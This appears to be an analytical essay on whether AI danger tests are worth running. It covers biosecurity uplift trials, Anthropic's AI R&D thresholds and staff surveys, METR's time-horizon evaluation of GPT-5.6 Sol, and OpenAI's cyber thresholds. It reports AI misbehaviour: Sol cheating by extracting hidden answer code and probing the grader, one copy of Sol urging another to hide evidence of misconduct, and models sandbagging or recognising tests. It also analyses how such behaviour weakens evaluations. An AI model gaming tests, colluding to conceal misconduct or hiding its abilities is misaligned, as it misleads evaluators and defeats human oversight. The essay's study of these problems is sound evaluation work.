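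A trial can also gain statistical power by measuring an outcome that more people achieve. If half of the internet group complete an intermediate step, the trial needs about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% in the AI group. But completing one step is less direct evidence of danger than completing the whole sequence.

### What it would be worth to know

A decision-maker can work out what a test is worth before running it. In the publishing example, where A = 1, B = 19 and the probability of danger is 10%, the expected loss is 0.90 from restricting and 1.90 from publishing.

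The expected value of perfect information is the amount by which the expected loss would fall if the decision-maker learned the truth before choosing:

value of perfect information = lowest expected loss now − expected loss when choosing with the truth known.

If the company knew which models were dangerous, it would restrict those and publish the rest. Its loss would be zero, so perfect information is worth 0.90. As *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* explains for medical tests, this is the most that any further research can be worth. A test that costs more than that is not worth running, however accurate it is.

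Real tests make mistakes. The expected value of sample information is the corresponding figure for a particular imperfect test:

value of a test = lowest expected loss now − average of the lowest expected losses after each possible result.

If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 80 of them and misses 20. It clears 810 of the 900 safe models and wrongly flags 90. Only 2.4% of the models that pass are dangerous, so the company should publish the models that pass and restrict the rest. The losses are 20 × 19 = 380 for the missed models and 90 × 1 = 90 for the restricted safe ones, or 0.47 per model. The test is worth 0.90 − 0.47 = 0.43, a little under half as much as perfect information.

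When the company would otherwise restrict the model, the same value comes from a shorter formula, with p as the probability of danger:

value = (1 − p) × specificity × A − p × (1 − sensitivity) × B.

The first part is the gain from freeing safe models (0.81 here), and the second is the harm from dangerous models that pass the test (0.38 here). If the harm exceeds the gain, the company should ignore a pass, so the test is worth nothing.

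This happens if sensitivity falls to 50%. The test then misses 50 dangerous models, which make up 5.8% of the 860 that pass. Since that is above 5%, the test is worthless even if it is free. The same is true at any sensitivity below about 57%. The laboratory trial's power to detect a doubling was 28%, about half of that, so in this example publishing whenever such a trial finds no significant difference would do more harm than good.

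Even a perfect laboratory trial wouldn't give perfect information about danger, because it couldn't show how many people would attempt an attack. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes a separate measure, the expected value of partial perfect information, for learning one unknown exactly while the others stay uncertain. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model gives dangerous uplift and a separate 50% chance that capable attackers would use it. Multiplied together, these give the 10% in the example.

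If the company learned whether the uplift exists, it would publish the model in the 80% of cases where it doesn't. In the other 20%, it would restrict the model and be wrong half the time, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Knowing whether the uplift exists is therefore worth 0.80. Knowing whether the attackers exist is worth 0.50, because if they do, the probability of danger is still only 20% and the company has to restrict many safe models. With these figures, a perfect trial would be worth more than perfect intelligence about attackers, but the order would reverse if the two probabilities were swapped.

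### The cost of waiting

Suppose the test with 80% sensitivity takes half of the model's useful life. If the company keeps the model restricted during the test, the result can reduce losses only in the second half, so its value falls from 0.43 to about 0.21.

If the company hosts the model instead, B is 4, and releasing it at once has an expected loss of only 0.40. The company can also withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards if the test goes badly. The options compare as follows.

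| | Publish the weights (B = 19) | Host the model (B = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict it and never test | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Release it and never test | 1.90 | 0.40 |
| Restrict it until the test is done | 0.685 | 0.535 |
| Release it and test meanwhile | Not possible to reverse | 0.285 |

For the hosted model, the test is well worth running if the model is in use in the meantime, but holding back release until the test is done is worse than releasing without any test. One of the trial's organisers draws a similar distinction in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The post proposes trials about every six months, with cheaper benchmark tests of each model in between, but only where a developer can still tighten safeguards after release and misuse is unlikely in the meantime.

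The laboratory trial shows how quickly a careful test can fall behind new models. Four people worked on it for more than a year, according to METR, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. If a model's useful life is six months, eight weeks of laboratory work takes up about 31% of that time, which reduces a value of 0.43 to about 0.30. The paper appeared nearly eight months after the first session, when a model with a six-month useful life would already have been obsolete.

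Developers seem to be moving towards shorter tests. Some testers now get days instead of weeks before a release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and they often share a single connection to the model, which limits how much they can run. A shorter test delays the decision less but also finds less. In the publishing example, a one-week test with 65% sensitivity is worth about 0.14, less than half the value of the eight-week test. A one-day test with 50% sensitivity is worth nothing, despite the shorter delay.

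### Money and later models

All these values are multiples of A, the cost of restricting a safe model, so comparing them with the cost of a trial requires a dollar figure for A. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. If A is $10 million, a test worth 0.43A is worth $4.3 million. After delay halves that value, the test is worth about $2.1 million, only slightly more than the trial cost. If A is only $1 million, the company should apply the restrictions and skip the trial.

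A trial with 640 people would cost about $8 million if costs rose in proportion to its size. Costs would probably rise more slowly, because METR reports that most of them are fixed and that adding another AI model to a trial is straightforward. A joint trial can also compare several models with the same internet group. With 320 people per group, testing three models would take 1,280 people in a joint trial, compared with 1,920 in separate trials.

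A trial is also worth more if it informs later decisions, although its results become less informative with each new version of the model. Suppose a model passes the test with 80% sensitivity, which leaves a 2.4% probability of danger, and that each new version has a 2% chance of becoming dangerous if the last one was safe. The probability rises to 4.4% for the next version and 6.3% for the one after, so the old result would support publishing the first but not the second. Evidence of danger stays informative for longer, because a more capable version of a dangerous model is probably dangerous too.

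Some of what a trial shows becomes more useful with time. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls ninefold to 900-fold a year, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025). An ability that only an expensive system has today may therefore soon be available to many people, and testing for it early gives governments time to prepare. The trial's internet group will also help researchers interpret later trials, because experts had disagreed about how many novices could do such work at all. But only five of the group's 76 members succeeded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

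### Keeping up with improving models

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how well a set of tests keeps up as AI improves. They put danger on a single scale and give the tests a detection rate at each point on it. Evaluators then estimate how dangerous a model is from the highest level that any test detects. If the detection rate is constant, the probability that the tests miss a model that has crossed a threshold is

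probability of a miss = e^(−detection rate × distance past the threshold).

With a detection rate of 0.5, the tests miss 61% of models one unit past the threshold but only 8% of models five units past it. Sensitivity therefore depends on how far past the threshold the dangerous models are. With a rate of 2, the tests miss 14% of models one unit past the threshold. The publishing example requires a sensitivity of 57%, which tests with a rate of 0.5 reach only for models at least 1.7 units past the threshold.

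The probability of missing a threshold crossing rises sharply if there are too few tests for capabilities just above the threshold. In one of Bova and colleagues' scenarios, the threshold is at 5 on a ten-point scale and the detection rate drops above 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for harder tests. When capability reaches the top of the scale, there is still a 40% chance that the crossing has been missed, compared with just under 10% if the detection rate stays the same. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, the chance is over 80%.

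Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a testing budget between dangers close to what current models can do and more severe ones. If an evaluator tests only for dangers near the current level, its estimates fall further behind as models improve. An evaluator that tests only around a distant threshold may not see the danger approaching. Starting late also leaves less time to build the tests and fewer past results to use in deciding what to target.

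The model assumes that tests never raise false alarms and that all dangers fit on one scale, but neither is true. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real detection rates are hard to infer from published evaluations. Without those rates, nobody can calculate what a test is worth. Developers could estimate them by giving an AI model a harmless but difficult ability, hiding it from the testers and counting how often the testers find it.

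### Who has published such an analysis

No AI developer or regulator appears to have published a value-of-information analysis of a capability test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published one for chemical testing. Its *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* compares traditional assessments of a chemical's toxicity with a quicker one based on a five-day study of gene activity. The case study uses a framework from *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022), which includes the cost of delay as well as the cost and accuracy of the test.

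In one scenario in a presentation by EPA (2023), the expected social cost over 20 years is $293 billion without further information. Removing all uncertainty about toxicity would reduce that by $154 billion. The quick test, if it caused no delay, would reduce it by $133 billion, or 86% as much. According to its summary, EPA (2023), the agency most often preferred the quick test under the exposure scenarios and assumptions it considered.

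That doesn't mean the quicker AI test is usually better. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* compares hypothetical toxicity tests and finds that cutting a test's time or cost to a fifth can matter more than cutting its uncertainty to a fifth. Accuracy becomes about as important as speed and cost when the decision depends on small differences in risk, as it does for a model close to the break-even probability.

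The closest equivalent for AI is a survey about the laboratory trial, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. It included 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Respondents also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. It was 0.7% for a scenario in which a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

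The survey therefore measures how much a result would change people's estimates of risk, which is half of the analysis. It doesn't cover which decision would change or what that decision would cost. To illustrate that other half, suppose a fivefold uplift adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly probability of a $1 trillion outbreak, which is $4 billion of expected damage a year, and that new safeguards across the industry would cost $500 million a year and prevent half of that damage. The safeguards are then worth imposing if the probability of a fivefold uplift is above 25%.

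If that probability is 5%, a government shouldn't impose the safeguards without further evidence. A trial the size of the 2025 trial would have about 99% power to detect a fivefold uplift, and a 2.5% chance of finding an uplift when there is none. Ignoring delay, it would be worth about $62 million in the first year, more than 30 times what the 2025 trial cost. Most of the inputs are invented, but a trial would be worthwhile unless they were badly wrong.

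### Objections to the calculation

The probability of a fivefold uplift is one input that could easily be badly wrong. If it is 1% instead of 5%, the trial is worth only about $2.5 million. If it is 0.5%, the trial is worth nothing, because a significant result would more likely be a false alarm than a real effect, so the government still shouldn't impose the safeguards. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, so many of them would presumably choose a low probability. People on either side can pick the probability that gives the answer they want, as they can in disputes over new laws.

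Regulators outside AI have faced the same difficulty. A presentation by IEc, a consultancy, cites a report in which the EPA's scientific advisers called these analyses valuable but hard to do, because they need a lot of data on how probabilities would change with new information. It also cites a recommendation to use the approach informally, by asking how information would affect a decision-maker's behaviour.

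An analyst can also calculate the value for a range of probabilities. The results below are for the test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the publishing example.

| Probability of danger | Better action without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Publish | 0 |
| 2% | Publish | 0.21 |
| 5% | Either | 0.67 |
| 10% | Restrict | 0.43 |
| 15% | Restrict | 0.20 |
| 20% | Restrict | 0 |

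The test has some value if the probability that the model is dangerous is between about 0.7% and 19%. Two experts who put that probability at 2% and 15% disagree about whether to publish the model, but they should pay almost the same amount for the test. The first would publish without it and is paying to catch a dangerous model, while the second would restrict the model and is paying to find out whether it is safe to release. Experts can therefore find it easier to agree on running the test than on how likely the model is to be dangerous.

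If catastrophic losses leave B with no upper limit, publishing has an infinite expected loss at any probability of danger above zero, and only a test that never misses a dangerous model could justify it. A larger but finite B also makes an imperfect test less useful for lifting a restriction. With a 10% probability of danger, the same test becomes worthless once B is more than about 40 times A. At 99 times A, a test would need a sensitivity of about 92% to be useful, and at 999 times, about 99%. If the company would otherwise publish the model, a higher B instead makes the test more valuable.

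Anyone who uses the method must therefore put a limit on B, which some people will find objectionable when the harm includes human extinction. But B covers only the harm the restriction would prevent, which may be far smaller than the whole catastrophe if other developers offer similar models. A decision-maker who still can't name a limit should say that no available test could change the decision, and should not pay for one.

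People can also ask for a test in order to delay a decision. Suppose a hosted model is already in use and has a 30% probability of danger, above the break-even probability of 20%. Restricting it at once has an expected loss of 0.70. If the company leaves it in use while running the 80% test for half of the model's life, the expected loss is 0.755, which is worse than restricting it without a test. If the company restricts the model during the test, the loss falls to 0.505. The test is useful only if the worse option isn't left in place while it runs. Opponents of a model that is probably safe can also use delay, keeping it off the market by asking for one more study.

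Bova and colleagues describe a related danger they call motivated reasoning, in which a company under pressure to meet a deadline dismisses an early warning as a false alarm and then runs more tests to justify the dismissal. If the company can order three independent tests and rely on whichever result it likes best, a dangerous model stays restricted only if all three flag it. Three tests with 80% sensitivity then work like one with 51% sensitivity. In the publishing example, with a prior probability of 10%, a model that passes at least one of the three has a 5.1% chance of being dangerous, which is just too high to publish. The company would have spent three times as much on testing and made the evidence worthless. To prevent this, a regulator could require the company to register each test before running it, with a deadline and the result that would change its decision, and to report every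 test.

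## Judging whether AI is speeding up AI research

It was hard to measure AI's effect in the laboratory trial because so few novices succeeded, and it is hard to measure in tests of AI research because the leading models now pass nearly all of them. Developers watch this ability because AI systems that can do AI research might speed up their own improvement. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic warned that progress could become too fast for its current ways of assessing and reducing risk. As its tests stopped distinguishing between models, the company relied more on staff surveys and measurements of its own pace of progress. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy that sets out what it must do when a model becomes more capable.

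### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

Until that rewrite, a model would cross Anthropic's "AI R&D-4" threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic would then have needed ASL-3 security and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. A higher threshold, AI R&D-5, covered a "dramatic acceleration" in how fast models improve and required security against theft by governments.

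Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 describes a single threshold that a model can cross in two ways. Either the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, probably because AI had automated research. Anthropic's measure of dramatic acceleration is a sustained twofold speedup attributable to AI.

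Replacing a whole staff, including its most senior members, is much harder than replacing one beginner, so a model could have crossed AI R&D-4 without crossing the new threshold. The burden of proof, which the old policy placed on Anthropic, also appears to have moved. The Opus 5 card's wording is that a model crosses the new threshold if Anthropic determines that it has, so inconclusive evidence leaves the model below the threshold.

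In the new policy, "twofold" means a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve, as if two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace took one. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after some readers thought the term might refer to researchers' productivity. In a November 2025 survey, the median estimate among heavy users of Opus 4.5 was that it had doubled their productivity. If those estimates were accurate and the threshold measured productivity, the model would have met it before the policy took effect.

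### Tests that the models outgrew

Anthropic built its automated research tests to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. A model that failed them probably lacked the skills to speed up research much. The limits below are the hardest Anthropic reported for four of the tests, and each figure is the model's reported result.

| Test | Limit | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
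| Making low-level code run faster | 300 times | 252 times | 427 times | 449 times |
| Making a small language model train faster | 4 times | 17 times | 34 times | 69 times |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% | 69% | 66% | 81% |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |

Opus 5 did not beat the limit on either the compiler or the forecasting task. But Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers comparable to Opus 5 at AI research, had already beaten the forecasting limit. On a separate set of small research projects with a rule-out limit of 0.6, Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612.

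Suppose that 95% of models capable of dangerous acceleration pass a test, along with 30% of other models. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test, failing lowers that chance to 0.8% and passing raises it to 26%. Once almost every model passes, a pass leaves the chance at about 10%. Anthropic is right that passing such a test isn't a sign of danger, but the company has lost its easiest way of showing that a model is below the threshold, at a time when better models are more likely to cross it.

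The code result for Opus 4.6 also shows how much measured performance depends on elicitation. With Anthropic's standard setup, the model made the code 190 times faster, well below the limit of 300, which the company equates with about 40 hours of expert work. An experimental setup raised the result to 427. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools had limited the model's performance, so a result below a limit may reflect the tools more than the model's ability.

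Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results, often under time pressure. A model with harmful goals could use that work to hide its abilities. The company found no evidence of such goals and thought the risk was insignificant for this model, but it expected the problem to grow as staff accept code they don't fully understand.

### Asking the people who do the work

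With the automated tests nearly exhausted, Anthropic surveyed its employees. Eighteen technical staff, most of them recruited from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4.5 on their own research. Anthropic had decided in advance that the survey would rule out AI R&D-4 if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely replace a junior researcher and the median productivity gain was below threefold. None of them thought the model could completely replace a junior researcher, although two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats.

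Even if eight of the 18 respondents had said that the model could already replace a junior colleague, under the rule the survey would still have counted as evidence that it could not. That would be reasonable if heavy users tended to exaggerate, but Anthropic had no record of past surveys to show how often they were right.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people from a wider range of jobs and did not set a rule for what result would rule out the capability. It asked whether three months of better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do the job. Some of the five more optimistic respondents had given other answers that didn't fit, such as very low estimates of how much the model helped them. Anthropic contacted all five, and each had either been thinking of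 an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported the final result as none out of 16.

Checking inconsistent answers is good practice, but Anthropic doesn't report asking the other eleven whether they had misunderstood the question. Following up with only one side can move the total only away from that side. Even if every answer was right, a result of none out of 16 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to 17% of similar staff holding the opposite view. Anthropic called this case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

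Anthropic then published the report on misalignment that AI R&D-4 would have required, much as it had applied precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had promised in November to publish such a report for every leading model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to make close calls. The survey could therefore no longer change whether Anthropic wrote the report.

### Why more output need not mean faster progress

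A later survey gave a larger estimate of AI's help. According to the news site gentic.news, the median respondent among 130 research staff polled in March 2026 estimated that Claude Mythos Preview increased output about fourfold. Yet the July card for Opus 5 reports that AI speeds up Anthropic's overall progress by less than a sustained doubling.

Both could be true, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest to be done at the old speed. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, then

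overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s).

Suppose that writing code takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it four times faster. Their work as a whole becomes 1.43 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, their work would be only 1.67 times faster. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has encountered it because people can't review Claude's growing output of code fast enough. The company also says the acceleration is concentrated in engineering rather than in research judgement, such as choosing which experiments are worth running.

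In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, but the company found no sustained twofold acceleration. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, Anthropic's research would be 1.35 times as fast. If AI also made the remaining 74% one and a half times faster, the total speedup would be just over twofold. An index value of 26% is therefore compatible with a speedup below or above twofold, depending mostly on how much AI helps with the work that people still lead.

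Anthropic's own models rated which work Claude had led, so their errors could inflate the index. Suppose they recognised 90% of the work Claude led and wrongly credited it with 10% of the rest. A measured 26% would then mean a true share of 20%. But with those error rates, the index would have been at least 10% in February too, and it was below 1%. If Anthropic used the same method for both months, false credit probably explains little of the rise. This comparison wouldn't show whether the models began wrongly crediting Claude more often as the work became harder to follow.

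Judging whether AI caused an acceleration is harder still. Suppose progress is 2.4 times as fast as before, and that extra computing power and staff would have made it 1.5 times as fast without AI. AI then accounts for a factor of 1.6, which is below the threshold. If computing power and staff would have made progress only 1.1 times as fast, AI accounts for a factor of about 2.2, which is above it. Two analysts who agree on the total speedup could therefore disagree about whether AI's contribution crossed the threshold.

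Anthropic tracks the pace of AI progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Opus 5 scored 162.1, with an uncertainty range of 158.0 to 167.3 that includes Mythos 5's score of 161.3. Both models are above the earlier trend, as Mythos Preview was. Anthropic saw no further acceleration in the Opus 5 result but called the evidence inconclusive. It also looks for jumps in how much its staff use a new model, and found none with Opus 5.

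Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic withholds many of its internal measures for competitive reasons. METR has seen somewhat more, because Anthropic gave it an unpublished document with an internal review and some results of the company's monitoring for acceleration. Anthropic supplied the document for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a company risk report from February 2026. Outside review is especially useful here because the developer decides both what to measure and what counts as AI's contribution.

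The word "sustained" creates a further delay. It keeps Anthropic from reacting to one unusually good month, but if confirming a doubling takes six months of data, AI will by then have advanced as much as it used to in a year. Work on safeguards that take a long time to build would have to start on weaker evidence.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR measures research-related ability from outside the AI companies. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in minutes, or fail it.

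In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal how METR would check the final one. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

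| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because cheating can be counted in different ways. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds three times without cheating, fails three times without cheating, and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards the four attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so the same ten attempts can put the horizon below, at or above the length tested.

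METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may understate what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

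Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the decision-maker's threshold. Suppose a company would tighten its safeguards once a model could do a month of skilled work, about 170 hours. If cheating counts as failure, even the top of the interval is far below that threshold. If cheating counts as success, the model is above it. If METR discards the cheating, the interval extends well to either side. All three methods would give a clear answer only for a threshold below five hours, which many models have already passed.

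An imprecise measurement can be good enough if its whole range falls on one side of the level that might change a decision. In an earlier evaluation, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes. Even the top of that range was under six hours, and METR judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. As horizons approach lengths that might change a decision, METR needs more long tasks and a reliable way to detect cheating on them.

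METR nevertheless concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That is a sensible basis for an estimate, but a trend is least useful for spotting the kind of sudden jump this threshold is meant to catch. The conclusion depends mainly on what METR already believed about p, because its own test did little to change that belief.

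OpenAI also had some control over publication, because METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. If METR would never alter a conclusion, this right doesn't make a reassuring report less credible. But it makes the absence of a report harder to interpret, and if OpenAI blocked alarming reports, the published ones would look more reassuring than the full set. OpenAI's choice of which scores to share is a more direct concern, because METR used those scores to reach its conclusion.

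### When a model recognises a test

Cheating makes a high score hard to trust. Low scores can be unreliable too, because a model that recognises a test can deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It can also behave better than it would in ordinary use. Either way, a dangerous model may produce the same reassuring result as a safe one, which makes that result weaker evidence that the model is safe.

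OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested in their experiments rose from 2% to 20.6%. How much this weakens a test depends on what a dangerous model does with its awareness. In the worst case, it passes every test it recognises. A test that would otherwise catch 80% of dangerous models would then catch 78% at the lower rate of awareness and about 64% at the higher one.

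The publishing example assumes a 10% initial probability of danger and 90% specificity. A model that passes then has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous at the lower recognition rate and 4.3% at the higher one, both below the break-even probability of 5%. If the model recognised more than about 28% of tests, a pass could no longer justify publishing. The rates come from one set of experiments and needn't hold for other models or tests. Recognising a test may also not change how most models behave, in which case it hardly affects the result.

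A model may recognise a test without saying so, and counting only the cases where it mentions the test would miss this. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signals associated with test awareness and repeated its audits of the model's behaviour. For Opus 5, Anthropic used real company code and records of real work sessions, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary use. It found elevated awareness, though less than in some other recent models, and thought it unlikely that this had significantly undermined its conclusions. Its monitoring detected no sandbagging.

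Long use inside the company avoids part of this problem because staff use the model for real work. Anthropic gave the most weight to its own researchers' experience when it concluded that Opus 5 was not close to replacing them. A model hiding its ability would have to hold back for months while staying useful enough that staff keep using it. That is harder than deliberately failing a test, though staff also see only the abilities they think to use.

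Sol cheated fairly openly, and in some of the incidents OpenAI disclosed, one copy of the model tried to get another to hide evidence of misconduct. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour, because more serious tendencies would then probably have been found too. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved far less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

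This reasoning is consistent, but it means that no behavioural result can show that a developer has fixed the problem, because a well-behaved model would look the same as one that hides its bad behaviour well. METR says telling them apart would take deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide. In September 2026, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported increased uncertainty in its own risk assessment.

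### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's new policy took effect on 24 February 2026, about three weeks after the first version of the Opus 4.6 card. The company had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change loosened the company's obligations, though some of the new rules added to them.

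Anthropic replaced the promise with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its models together. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request external reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also treats the danger of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings as already applying to Opus 5. This is stricter than waiting for a model to cross AI R&D-4, because the company has to address the danger even if nobody can tell whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

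Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic explained that ruling out AI R&D-4 was increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". This is a good reason to change the threshold, but it doesn't explain why the company dropped the promise to pause. A model that crossed AI R&D-4 would have needed ASL-3 security and a report on misalignment, and Anthropic already had both for Opus 4.6. It could have treated every later model the same way without stopping work. The requirements for AI R&D-5 would have been harder to meet, because security against theft by governments is much more difficult to build.

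New evidence about the models doesn't explain the change either. In February, Anthropic had said that its case for ruling out AI R&D-4 was weaker than ever, and that near-future models would quite probably be able to cross it. If A and B had stayed the same, a higher probability of danger would have supported stricter rules. The looser promise makes sense only if the company thought a pause would have greater downsides than before, or prevent less harm.

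The condition about competitors suggests that it thought both. Suppose that A = 1 and B = 19 if no rival could build a similar model soon, so the break-even probability for a pause is 5%. If rivals are close behind and would cause nine-tenths of the same harm anyway, B falls to 1.9 and the break-even probability rises to 34%. If falling behind also doubles A, the probability rises to 51%. Evidence about how close rivals are helps show what a pause would achieve, but not whether the model is safe.

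The argument is weaker for harms that begin inside the company. If Anthropic's model sabotaged its research or escaped its control, a pause would have prevented that harm whatever its rivals were doing. If several companies rely on the same argument, each may decide that pausing alone would achieve little, and all of them may then continue even if every one would prefer a joint pause. A public promise to pause could have helped other companies make the same promise, and that benefit is lost when a company withdraws it.

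The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing that model under ASL-3 but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to reliably reach the right answer for Opus 5. This criticism is about how the company judges its evidence. Risk Reports and outside reviewers could help, since they expose weak reasoning to people who don't depend on the model's release, but they don't require anyone to stop if the reasoning turns out to be wrong.

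In April, Anthropic added to its policy that it may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. Under the old promise, employees who wanted to continue without adequate safeguards would have had to argue for an exception. Now, when a competitor is close behind, the employees who want to stop have to make the case, using tests that most new models pass.

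## OpenAI's cyber thresholds and the training pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training. It paused again in September, and both times it had to decide what evidence would be enough to restart. Over the same months, it raised its rating of its models' hacking ability from "High" to "Critical", its highest rating. It gave a model that rating four days after restarting its largest training run. OpenAI was weighing three kinds of evidence: what a model can do, whether safeguards would prevent harm, and how the model behaves when it has a chance to break the rules. In August, the evidence of dangerous ability grew stronger, while the evidence about safeguards and behaviour became more reassuring.

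### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, has two thresholds for cyber ability, High and Critical. Both refer to zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. OpenAI described the High threshold in a post on cyber resilience and the Critical threshold in *Path to Astra* (2026).

| | High | Critical |
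|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites | Develop zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| When safeguards must be adequate | Before release | During development as well |

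The rule on timing matters because a model that can attack well-protected systems by itself could do damage before any customer uses it. The rule also makes the over-regulation loss A larger when OpenAI wrongly treats a model as Critical than when it wrongly treats one as High, because the mistake slows OpenAI's own research as well as burdening the model's users.

Neither definition includes a number, so somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends making the thresholds measurable and removing the leadership's power to override the group. The two recommendations support each other, because leadership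 can overrule advisers much more easily when nobody can show that a model has crossed a threshold.

### From a precaution to "cannot rule out"

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was a precaution, like Anthropic's with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI had already been planning as if every new model might reach that level. As at Anthropic, preparing early lowered A, since later models would probably need the same safeguards.

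The step to Critical began with much less evidence. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of preliminary tests and expert judgement. The company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, a system that takes actions with software tools.

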